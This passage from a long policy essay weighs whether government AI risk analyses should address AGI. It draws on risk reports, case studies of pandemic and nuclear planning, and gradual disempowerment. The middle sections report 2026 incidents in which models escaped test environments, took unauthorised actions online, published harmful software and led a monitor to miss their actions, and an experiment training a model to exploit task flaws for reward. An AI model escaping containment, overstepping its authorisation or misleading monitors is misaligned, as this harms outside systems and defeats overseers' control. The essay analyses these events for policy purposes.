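The *Nature* editorial claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *AGI Hype*, another LessWrong post, sets out the incentive in four scenarios:

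| | Policy targets narrow AI | Policy targets AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | Effect on companies unclear | Effect on companies unclear |
| AGI does not arrive | Companies lose, because rules limit their actual products | Companies gain, because their actual products face few rules |

On these assumptions, a company does best by steering governments towards AGI, though the post concedes that nobody can present evidence of what executives intend. Loi and colleagues similarly argue that companies keep making money if AI stays controllable, and that if it doesn't, everyone dies and profits no longer matter.

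Both versions assume that rules meant for AGI cost companies nothing in the meantime. Illinois's law will require yearly outside audits of advanced models, which companies will have to pay for even if AGI never arrives.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in training advanced AI.) They accept that private funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in the year after ChatGPT's release, but think ChatGPT itself explains the rise more simply than talk of extinction does. They also point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products.

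Some AI executives have also argued that talk of AGI is a distraction. In 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called debating extinction by AGI "an absurd use of our time". Nick Clegg, then at Meta, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. So companies have argued against attention to AGI as well as benefiting from it. OpenAI's record is ambiguous too. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), the company opposed earlier state bills on advanced models and then endorsed the one in Illinois. It may have come to accept oversight, or it may have preferred a single standard to many that it couldn't afford to comply with.

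A company's motive for predicting AGI is not evidence that AGI won't come. *AGI Hype* recommends weighing research from across the field instead of relying on what companies say. Officials will find this harder if their government omits AGI from its own analysis, because they will depend more on the companies for information.

### How likely must a catastrophe be to deserve discussion?

Price and Connelly (2023) answered the editorial within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*, and the philosopher Huw Price developed the reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Price uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough guide to how unlikely a catastrophe must be before people can ignore it. He argues that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe.

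Price doesn't specify what corresponds to a flight. It could be the release of a model, a year of use or the whole history of AI, and the standard is far stricter in the last case than in the first. If it applies to a decade, a one-in-10-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, far below the 100,000 from near-term harms in the earlier example. A risk can therefore be large enough to deserve discussion but far too small to deserve most of the attention. Even the superforecasters' one-in-a-million estimate for extinction by 2030 is ten times Price's threshold.

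Price answers the objection that nobody has objective probabilities for AI by saying that objectivity is a matter of degree. Engineers had no large trials to rely on when they warned that cold weather could destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*, and they were right. Price also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to dismiss the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the burden of proof concerns restrictions on people's freedom, so the two views don't conflict.

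The reply is less effective against the claim about resources. Price agrees that time and money are limited and recommends that the same community work on both kinds of risk. That is a good reason to mention AGI in a report on AI, but it isn't enough to decide how much of the report AGI should take up.

### Agreeing on policies but not on reasons

Stix and Maas suggest that the two camps don't need to settle their argument. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people support the same measure for different reasons, as the states that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the underlying dispute won't end soon. For example, one person might want rules against AI-generated disinformation to protect the next election, while another might want them because a misinformed public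 would cope badly with more dangerous AI later.

Stix and Maas also give a tactical reason for AI researchers to avoid public feuds. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who agreed on specific goals helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Nanotechnology researchers fell into a public feud in 2003, which Stix and Maas think cost the field political influence. If officials see AI researchers quarrelling, they may likewise treat them as rival lobbies and ignore both sides.

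Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can break down without warning as AI changes, because nobody has worked out their limits. They can also be reduced to slogans such as "responsible AI" that commit nobody to anything. Agreeing on policy also doesn't settle how to divide a budget. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the distraction argument but accept that some choices involve a trade-off, because work such as removing bias from training data might do little to prevent extinction.

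### Has attention to present harms delayed preparation for severe ones?

If attention is limited, focusing on present harms could also draw it away from AGI. The nearest thing to a test case is California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. A weaker law on catastrophic risk passed in 2025, after a delay of about a year. One of Newsom's objections was that the bill left out smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive, which is close to saying that it addressed the wrong harms. But he also cited the burden on the state's AI companies, an objection that would have applied even if nobody had been worried about deepfakes.

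Connecticut is a similar case. In 2026 its legislators protected whistleblowers at companies that develop advanced models, but did not require those companies to assess risks or report serious incidents. Brennen notes that the Trump administration has consistently opposed state laws on advanced models, so lawmakers had a reason unrelated to chatbots or deepfakes to leave those requirements out.

Hoes and Gilardi's design could help test the claim that attention to present harms crowds out preparation for severe ones, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks as well. But their article gives effect sizes only for the headlines about existential risk, so this claim, like its opposite, is supported by anecdotes but little proof.

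One of the two kinds of delay may be harder to make up for than the other. Winter and Bullock assume in *Radical Optionality* that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern AI that transforms society, and so can't wait until such AI exists to start. Illinois's audits, for instance, don't begin until 2028, and some of the forecasters discussed earlier think AGI could well arrive before then. Delay in addressing present harms also hurts people, because a law passed in 2028 won't help someone who loses a home to a faulty algorithm this year.

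## Can a near-term analysis catch the gravest risks without discussing AGI?

Delays in studying AGI would matter less if governments' work on today's AI already protected people from the worst outcomes. It might do so if the most likely paths to catastrophe involve systems that exist now, or if policies written for those systems also work on much more capable ones.

### Routes to catastrophe that need no AGI

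In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing power. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. For example, if people had learned to ignore official announcements after years of AI-generated fakes, a government might fail to contain an epidemic it could have stopped a decade earlier.

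An analyst could study every one of these harms and still miss the accumulative risk, because it comes from their combination. If a privacy regulator, an election commission and a cybersecurity agency each write a report, nobody has the job of working out what happens when all three problems occur together. Defenders of the hypothesis also need to explain more fully why the damage would be permanent, since societies have recovered from overlapping wars, famines and epidemics before.

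Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who treat existing AI as a risk factor, start from dangers people already worry about, such as nuclear war, and look for ways AI could make them more likely. In some of these cases nobody misuses the AI and nothing malfunctions. The technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, which researchers call a structural risk. One path from AI to catastrophe goes roughly like this:

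1. Officials in one country come to see a rival's progress in AI as a threat. A US commission on AI and national security, for example, warned that America's technological lead was in danger.
2. Both governments start to treat AI as a race, which makes it harder for them to cooperate, even on matters unrelated to AI.
3. To keep up, developers skip safety precautions and armed forces invest in autonomous weapons.
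4. The rivalry hardens into something like a cold war, which makes fighting more likely and takes resources away from other global dangers.
5. War breaks out, and the countries fighting it turn to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Even a small increase in the chance of a war between great powers could cause large expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a war over a decade is 2%, and that the war would have a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. If rivalry over AI raised the chance of war to 2.2%, the chance of losing that many people would rise by 0.02 percentage points. That is 160,000 additional expected deaths, more than the 100,000 from near-term harms in the earlier worked example.

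No step on this path requires AGI to exist, but the path is hard to describe today without mentioning it. The expectation of superintelligence partly drives the race, as President Trump's remark to the United Nations suggests. An analyst who never discusses that expectation can report that the two countries are competing but will struggle to explain why they might take such large risks to win.

Misuse is easier to cover without discussing AGI, because an attacker who uses AI to help make a pathogen or break into a power grid needs a system that is good at one dangerous thing, and evidence about this already exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company has seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models could help with biological weapons, and has blocked possible attempts at misuse.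 According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters, and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A competent auditor could find a fault like that without having a view on AGI.

A near-term analysis can include some of the gravest risks if the analyst follows effects across several steps and also considers harms that have not yet happened.

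### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that sounds near-term. People gradually lose influence over their economy, culture and government because those institutions no longer depend on them. The catastrophe happens without an AI rebellion or any single event that marks it.

Institutions serve people now partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers. A government that ignores its citizens risks strikes, lost revenue and an army that refuses orders. If AI did the work and ran the security forces, and taxes on AI's owners funded the government, these risks would be much smaller. Countries funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent, since their rulers depend less on taxing the population and are often less accountable to it.

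Losses in one area can then speed up losses in another. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for laws that favour AI, and people with less income have less power to resist. Each company or ministry that replaces staff with AI may be acting sensibly, because it would fall behind its competitors if it didn't.

The word "gradual" describes how the change happens and gives little indication of how capable the AI has to become. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will eventually compete with people in almost all social roles, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. A system or group of systems that could do this would meet most definitions of AGI. The scenario doesn't need superintelligence or a sudden jump in ability, but analysts rule it out if they assume that AI will always leave plenty of work for people.

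Narayanan and Kapoor make and defend roughly that assumption. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the price of a task tends to fall once machines can do it, so people move to other tasks, including some that don't exist yet. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. If they are right, institutions will still need people and the mechanism will stop. Their argument would be much weaker if AI could also control AI better and more cheaply than people can.

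A near-term analyst could still watch for early signs, such as a falling share of national income going to wages or a tax system that relies less on workers. But economists already have other explanations for a falling wage share, including globalisation and weaker unions. An official who saw the figures without knowing the theory would have little reason to connect them with a permanent loss of human influence.

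### Why a low reading may not last

The argument against relying on present systems is that some failures may require abilities those systems lack. A model that can't carry out a plan for several weeks can't deceive its developers for that long, however it was trained. Testers will correctly report that they found no such deception, but their finding will be little evidence of how a later model with that ability would behave.

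METR's work on Anthropic's models is the best current example. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

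An AI system may be safe because its safeguards are strong or because it can't yet do much harm, but only strong safeguards will keep it safe as it becomes more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues had little confidence in Anthropic's safeguards. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its document made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

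Anthropic's argument has a similar weak point. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that testers have missed, but thinks that if they did, its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also lists as a limitation of its analysis that dangerous abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

Earlier verdicts relied on similar evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also cited the models' limits as a reason for reassurance. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. But in January an early version of that model had broken into outside systems during a test, and Anthropic did not discover this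 until August. Because the break-in happened in testing, METR's statement about public use still stood, but the episode is a reason for caution about relying on a lack of known incidents.

The limits on capability are also becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

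A defender of narrow analysis can answer that officials should repeat the assessment whenever a new model appears. That is a good policy if assessments keep up. METR published its November review 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. At the rate METR estimated that month, the length of task AI could complete would have doubled in those 16 weeks. Repeating the assessment also works only if testers can recognise a new kind of failure, and the incidents of 2026 give some reason to doubt that they can.

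### What the 2026 incidents revealed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth case, from January. In all four cases, testers had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

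Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz summarises, the company wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", then withdrew that account. Amodei has since agreed that the company could have handled this better. The misconfiguration also can't explain a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

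In a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic blamed two kinds of misalignment. One was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to finish the task even when this could harm people. In the worst case, Mythos 5 put harmful software on a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the setting was simulated. But when researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies were much more likely to interpret it as signs of a real system.

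The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly behaved the same way, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers then built simulations to compare Mythos 5 with other models. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, and how often it tried to escape its test environment during ordinary technical work.

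| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Extrapolating from Opus 4.8 would have badly underestimated these tendencies in Mythos 5, and extrapolating from Mythos 5 would have overestimated them in later models. The tendencies do not simply grow with capability, which counts against critics who assume they must. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they come from simulations in which an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

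The assessment also shows weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. When one of its monitoring systems was later run on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the incident as having no real consequences. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

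All of this came from studying existing systems, so defenders of a narrow scope can fairly count it as a success. It also led to ordinary fixes, such as stricter isolation of tests, that make sense however AI develops. But the study couldn't establish what a more capable model would do. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment, no coordination between models and no aims beyond the assigned task. Those are the behaviours that people who fear AGI worry about most. Their absence in 2026 could mean that models trained this way never develop them, or that these models weren't capable enough for them to appear.

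Researchers can partly get round this by creating the failure they want to study. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks for reward, then gave it a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out. The altered version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested ever did. An analyst can use such experiments to learn about dangers that current products don't show. But the method covers only the failures that somebody thinks to create. Anthropic had never tried the combination of mixed signals and an unsolvable task that its models met by accident.

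### Resilience and nonproliferation

The policies that follow from a narrow analysis might still reduce severe risks, even if the analysis can't identify all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience would reduce these risks better than its main alternative, nonproliferation, which tries to limit dangerous capabilities to a few trusted actors.

They developed the argument in May 2026 in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its dangers could justify "extraordinary" government action. They propose three features of such action: it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, it burdens people not directly responsible for those harms, and it bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger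 its justification needs to be.

The government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models a few weeks later had all three. Officials acted because they feared misuse, the burden fell on the developer and its customers, and the Commerce Department used export controls instead of a law written for AI. Early access for government testers ranks much lower. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early access, done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

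Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to nonproliferation is that it depends on a single chokepoint. For nuclear weapons, that chokepoint is enriched uranium. It is hard to make, yet enforcement has still taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The methods for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to control which models people could publish and perhaps where researchers could work. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

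Resilience adds defences at many points. A biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures also protect against attackers who don't use AI. In cybersecurity, programs that find software flaws faster than any person have been free to download for years. Defenders adopted them and benefited more than attackers did, although for a time teenagers could bring down major shopping websites.

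That history is encouraging about harms people can recover from. A few bad years of website failures are tolerable, but one engineered pandemic might not be. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the US government has done little to build resilience, because building it requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, whereas the president can restrict a company acting alone. Even if a policy of resilience would work well, it offers little protection when governments don't carry it out.

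The dispute with Thompson is about misuse, and neither limiting release nor building resilience deals fully with loss of control. Limits on release don't cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, and resilience might not be enough against a superintelligence. If such a system were close, a delay of a few months might be worth more than Narayanan and Kapoor think, since researchers could use the time to test it.

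### Which policies depend on the answer?

The table compares six policies in two futures. In one, AI remains an ordinary technology that people control, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In the other, superintelligence is a few years away. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured how the policies would perform in either future.

| Policy | If AI stays ordinary | If superintelligence is near | Does the advice conflict? |
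|---|---|---|---|
| Require companies to report incidents | Helps regulators and rivals correct faults | Gives early evidence that models are getting harder to control | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | Exposes fraud and hidden defects | Exposes dangerous work that happens before any release | No |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Makes biological attacks harder, with or without AI | Closes one route to mass death, though a very capable system might find others | No |
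| Allow open release of the most capable models | Spreads the benefits and gives defenders good tools | Puts dangerous abilities beyond recall | Yes |
| License developers | Protects large companies and slows useful products | Gives officials a chance to stop a dangerous system | Yes |
| Concentrate development in a few organisations | Creates monopolies and worsens inequality | May slow the race, but gives a few people enormous power | Partly |

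Leaving AGI out makes little difference to whether a government should adopt the first three policies. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly find that people support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers whether or not they consider AI a normal technology. (They also point out that Congress and federal agencies had done almost nothing concrete about these measures.) A minister who wanted only policies from this group could accept an analysis that never mentioned AGI.

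The other three are different. Suppose an analyst considers only existing systems and recommends that companies remain free to publish their most capable models. The advice may be right, but it relies on the middle column of the table. If the analyst doesn't mention the other future, the minister won't know that the recommendation depends on a forecast. An analyst who recommends strict licensing because superintelligence is coming makes the same omission if they don't discuss the drawbacks of licensing in a future without it.

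How strongly the columns conflict depends on the details of each policy. A licence covering only the few companies that train the largest models would harm competition less than one covering every start-up. Developers of open models could wait to release a model until outsiders had tested it for a few months, which would do relatively little harm in the ordinary future. The delay would help in the other future only if the tests could detect the danger.

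Concentrating AI development in fewer organisations is the least clear-cut case, because even people who expect superintelligence soon disagree about it. Fewer developers would mean less pressure to skip precautions and fewer laboratories to inspect. But one organisation's mistake could then be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a government or company that kept control of a superintelligence might use it to rule everyone else. An analyst who decided that AGI is near would still have to compare the danger of a race with the danger of a monopoly.

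Leaving out AGI can also change the design of policies that everyone supports. An analyst who expects AI to stay ordinary would probably define a reportable incident by the damage it caused, such as injuries or financial losses. Under that definition, a company would have to report the harmful software that Mythos 5 published, but not a model's failed attempt to escape its test environment. Someone worried about loss of control might consider that attempt the most important event of the year.

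## What happened in other fields when extreme cases were left out?

Planners in other fields also have to decide which extreme cases to leave out, and events have since tested some of their decisions.

### The UK's plan for a flu pandemic

In 2019 many people, in Britain and abroad, believed that the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concludes that the country had prepared for the wrong one. The government's risk assessments contained two "reasonable worst-case scenarios" for infectious disease: a flu pandemic, and an outbreak of a new disease modelled on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003.

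| Risk assessment | UK deaths in a flu pandemic | UK deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

By June 2023 the UK had recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19. The planners had considered a far deadlier pandemic, but they left out a new disease other than flu that spread as widely, because they assumed that preparing for flu would prepare the country for any pandemic.

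The planners had good reasons to put flu first. It had caused three pandemics in the 20th century, and experts across the Western world considered it the greatest large-scale health threat. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, told the inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. But the low figures for other diseases are harder to defend. The government's expert committee had called an outbreak like SARS likely, and said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The health department then based its estimate of about 200 deaths on SARS alone, which left out the outbreaks the committee had said it could not estimate.

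Several government bodies told the inquiry that Covid-19 was a black swan. Hallett disagrees, because two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared since 2002, and one that spread more easily was foreseeable.

South Korea shows how a government might have prepared for the scenario that was left out. During a MERS outbreak in 2015, it quarantined about 17,000 people. Afterwards it added isolation beds and built up a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, South Korea soon found and isolated people who might spread the disease.

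In February 2016, British health officials ran an exercise in London called Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases. They discussed South Korea's experience and agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing and a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone and didn't complete some of them, including the briefing paper. British officials had therefore examined a small version of the missing scenario but made few preparations for it.

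Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 struck, told the inquiry that planning for flu was a smaller error than the "flawed doctrine" behind the UK's only pandemic strategy. That strategy, written in 2011, assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading and planned for coping with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in 15 weeks. Hancock had been responsible for it since 2018, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited. If he is right, though, adding a coronavirus to the list of scenarios would have achieved little by itself. Hallett thinks the two mistakes were connected. Plans for small outbreaks already relied on contact tracing, so planners who had considered the same disease at pandemic scale would have needed a way to trace far more people.

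The UK government expects to spend more than £376 billion because of Covid-19. Hallett says only that better preparation might have avoided some of the financial cost and human suffering, and accepts that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to be fully ready for an unknown disease on this scale.

In 2014 and 2016, the risk assessments also excluded any event with less than a one-in-20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. Weitzman criticised this kind of threshold, though it isn't why the assessments missed a coronavirus pandemic.

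### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant met its regulatory requirement to withstand a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami*. On 11 March 2011, water flooded most of the seaward side of the main building area to a height of 14 to 15 metres above the plant's reference level. That figure comes from the operator, TEPCO, in *Results of the investigation regarding tsunami arrived in Fukushima Daiichi* (2011). Three reactors were beyond saving. Synolakis and Kânoğlu, in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, call it the third most severe accident ever at a nuclear power plant. (The tsunami itself killed more than 15,000 people along the coast.)

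Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that planners had "grossly underestimated" the earthquake that a tsunami-proof design had to allow for. But in 2008 TEPCO calculated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima could produce a tsunami of nearly 16 metres, Japan Press reported in *TEPCO was aware of a possible large tsunami in Fukushima* (2011). Although this was almost three times the height the plant was designed for, and slightly higher than the actual flood, the company did not improve the plant's defences.

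A manager might well have wanted a second opinion before paying for a sea wall, since the plant complied with the rules and the higher figure came from a trial calculation about a hypothetical earthquake. But about three years passed, and cheaper precautions, such as moving emergency generators to higher ground, would probably have taken less time than a wall.

A tsunami about as high as the one at Fukushima hit the Onagawa nuclear plant, which survived "remarkably undamaged", so stronger defences were possible. TEPCO's analysts had already included the extreme case, but the company left it out when it decided what to build, so better analysis would not have been enough at Fukushima.

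### Climate change, where the outcome is still unknown

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) ask whether climate change could cause societies to collapse worldwide or even drive humans extinct. They call the subject "dangerously underexplored" and want researchers to study how this might happen. In a University of Cambridge press release, *Climate change* (2022), Luke Kemp says, as Weitzman did, that the range of possible temperatures has a fat tail. Kemp calls ignoring the worst cases "naive risk-management at best and fatally foolish at worst".

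*Betting on the best case* (Jehn and colleagues, 2021) tried to measure the neglect of higher warming. It compared how often reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, mentioned different amounts of warming with how likely each amount was. The reports mentioned warming of 3°C or more much less often than its probability would suggest, and 1.5°C and 2°C much more often. Kemp was also an author of this study, so it is not independent support for *Climate Endgame*.

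One innocent explanation for the pattern is that governments agreed in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C, and wanted to know what meeting those targets would involve. A count of mentions also can't show whether researchers have studied high warming too little, since some questions need more work than others.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied to *Climate Endgame* that researchers were already overusing extreme scenarios. Many studies of climate impacts assume very high emissions, which have become less plausible as clean energy has grown cheaper. They and Jehn and colleagues could both be right, because a study can use a high-emissions scenario without examining whether a society would survive it. Temperatures could also rise further than expected even with moderate emissions, if the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is in most models.

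Nobody can yet say how much harm, if any, has come from leaving out extreme warming. There may have been none if warming stays moderate or if governments would have made the same emissions cuts anyway. The dispute is still useful for thinking about AI because it shows that a field can partly neglect extreme cases and also partly overemphasize them. Researchers may use an extreme assumption constantly but rarely study its worst consequences.

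### The swine flu pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a flu virus normally found in pigs spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Doctors confirmed 13 cases, one fatal, and blood samples suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. The virus resembled the one associated with the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to be immune. Investigators found no human-to-human spread outside the camp.

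In March, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the entire population. It began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. In December, officials suspended the vaccinations because of evidence linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and is sometimes fatal.

Two Harvard academics, Neustadt and Fineberg, reconstructed the decision for the health department. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), shows how the experts' doubts failed to reach the White House. When scientific advisers met on 10 March, most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't tell one another. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, then wrote a memo warning of a "strong possibility". On 15 March the health secretary told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill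 a million Americans that year.

The health secretary's note also did not distinguish the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. If each chance was 2%, the chance of both was one in 2,500.

Even those odds might have justified making a vaccine. A one-in-2,500 chance of a million deaths amounts to 400 expected deaths. If vaccination prevented a third of them, the benefit would be worth more than $900 million at the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley use. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, put the program's direct cost at $137 million, or less than $500 million in 2006 prices. This estimate is very rough and leaves out side effects, but it shows that the officials were not necessarily wrong just because no pandemic came.

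Neustadt and Fineberg make a better criticism, that Sencer treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as one decision. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and needed an answer within weeks, but the government could have decided later whether to vaccinate people. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead, and he never got an answer.

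Sencer's staff argued against waiting because vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, and air travellers could spread flu across the country in that time. But the study's final chapter, *Reflections*, suggests that the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a trigger, meaning an observation agreed in advance that sets off a planned response. The trigger could have been a second outbreak of a certain size. Some leading sceptics claimed afterwards that they could have planned and carried out vaccination within two months if the virus had reappeared. If they were right, waiting would have spared people the side effects at a modest risk, but many people could have died in a real pandemic if vaccination had taken longer.

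Sencer, who lost his job soon after the campaign, and J. Donald Millar still defended it 30 years later. They write that when lives are at stake, it is "better to err on the side of ...", but they accept that the decision to start vaccinating deserves serious debate. Their principle is less helpful when acting also puts lives at risk, as it did once the vaccine seemed to be harming people. A false alarm may also make the public less willing to believe the next warning, though Neustadt and Fineberg found no good information on whether this one did.

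### How far the comparison with AI goes

All these hazards had precedents or physical models. Doctors had already treated patients with two dangerous coronaviruses, and engineers can calculate the tsunami that a given earthquake would produce. The catastrophe that AGI might cause has neither, and forecasters have no reference class for it. The most damaging finding against the British planners, that they ignored a foreseeable danger, therefore doesn't easily apply to AI analysts who leave out AGI.

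The swine flu case is closer in one respect, because the experts had good records of only three pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every 11 years and that the next was imminent. Neustadt and Fineberg list "overconfidence by specialists in theories spun from meagre evidence" first among the features of the affair. Theories about how a superintelligence would behave rest on even less evidence, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain it would be deadly or certain it would be harmless.

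Governments can still prepare for a threat that has no precedent. In 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", an unknown disease that could cause the next pandemic, to its list of research priorities. Nobody could make a vaccine for Disease X in advance, but governments could train contact tracers and build laboratories that would be useful whatever the disease turned out to be. It is less obvious how to prepare for AGI in this way. Epidemiologists know roughly how any infectious disease spreads, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how people would lose control of an advanced AI.

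The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Covid-19 and Fukushima are famous because disaster followed, so they make leaving out extreme cases look like a mistake more often than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that planners ignore 1,000 unlikely dangers, each with a 1% chance of happening in the next decade. About ten will happen. Each may lead to an inquiry, which will find that someone should have planned for it, but nobody will hold an inquiry into the other 990. The swine flu example has the opposite bias, because people remember the campaign for what went wrong.

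To find out how often leaving out an extreme case is a mistake, researchers would need a complete list of what planners excluded at a particular time and a record of what happened afterwards. To judge whether the planners should have included more, they would also need to compare the cost of planning with the damage it would have prevented. Suppose planners ignored 1,000 dangers, ten of which led to disasters, and planning for all of them would have cost £10 million each, or £10 billion in total. If planning would have avoided £5 billion of damage in each disaster, it would have saved £50 billion, and ignoring the dangers was a bad policy even though it did no harm 99% of the time. If planning would have avoided only £500 million of damage in each disaster, or £5 billion in total, ignoring the dangers was cheaper.

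The record of past mistakes also tends to understate the risk of leaving out extreme cases, because no government would be left to investigate a mistake that caused human extinction. A long history of surviving such omissions is therefore weak evidence that the next one is safe.

### Stating a scope and going back to it

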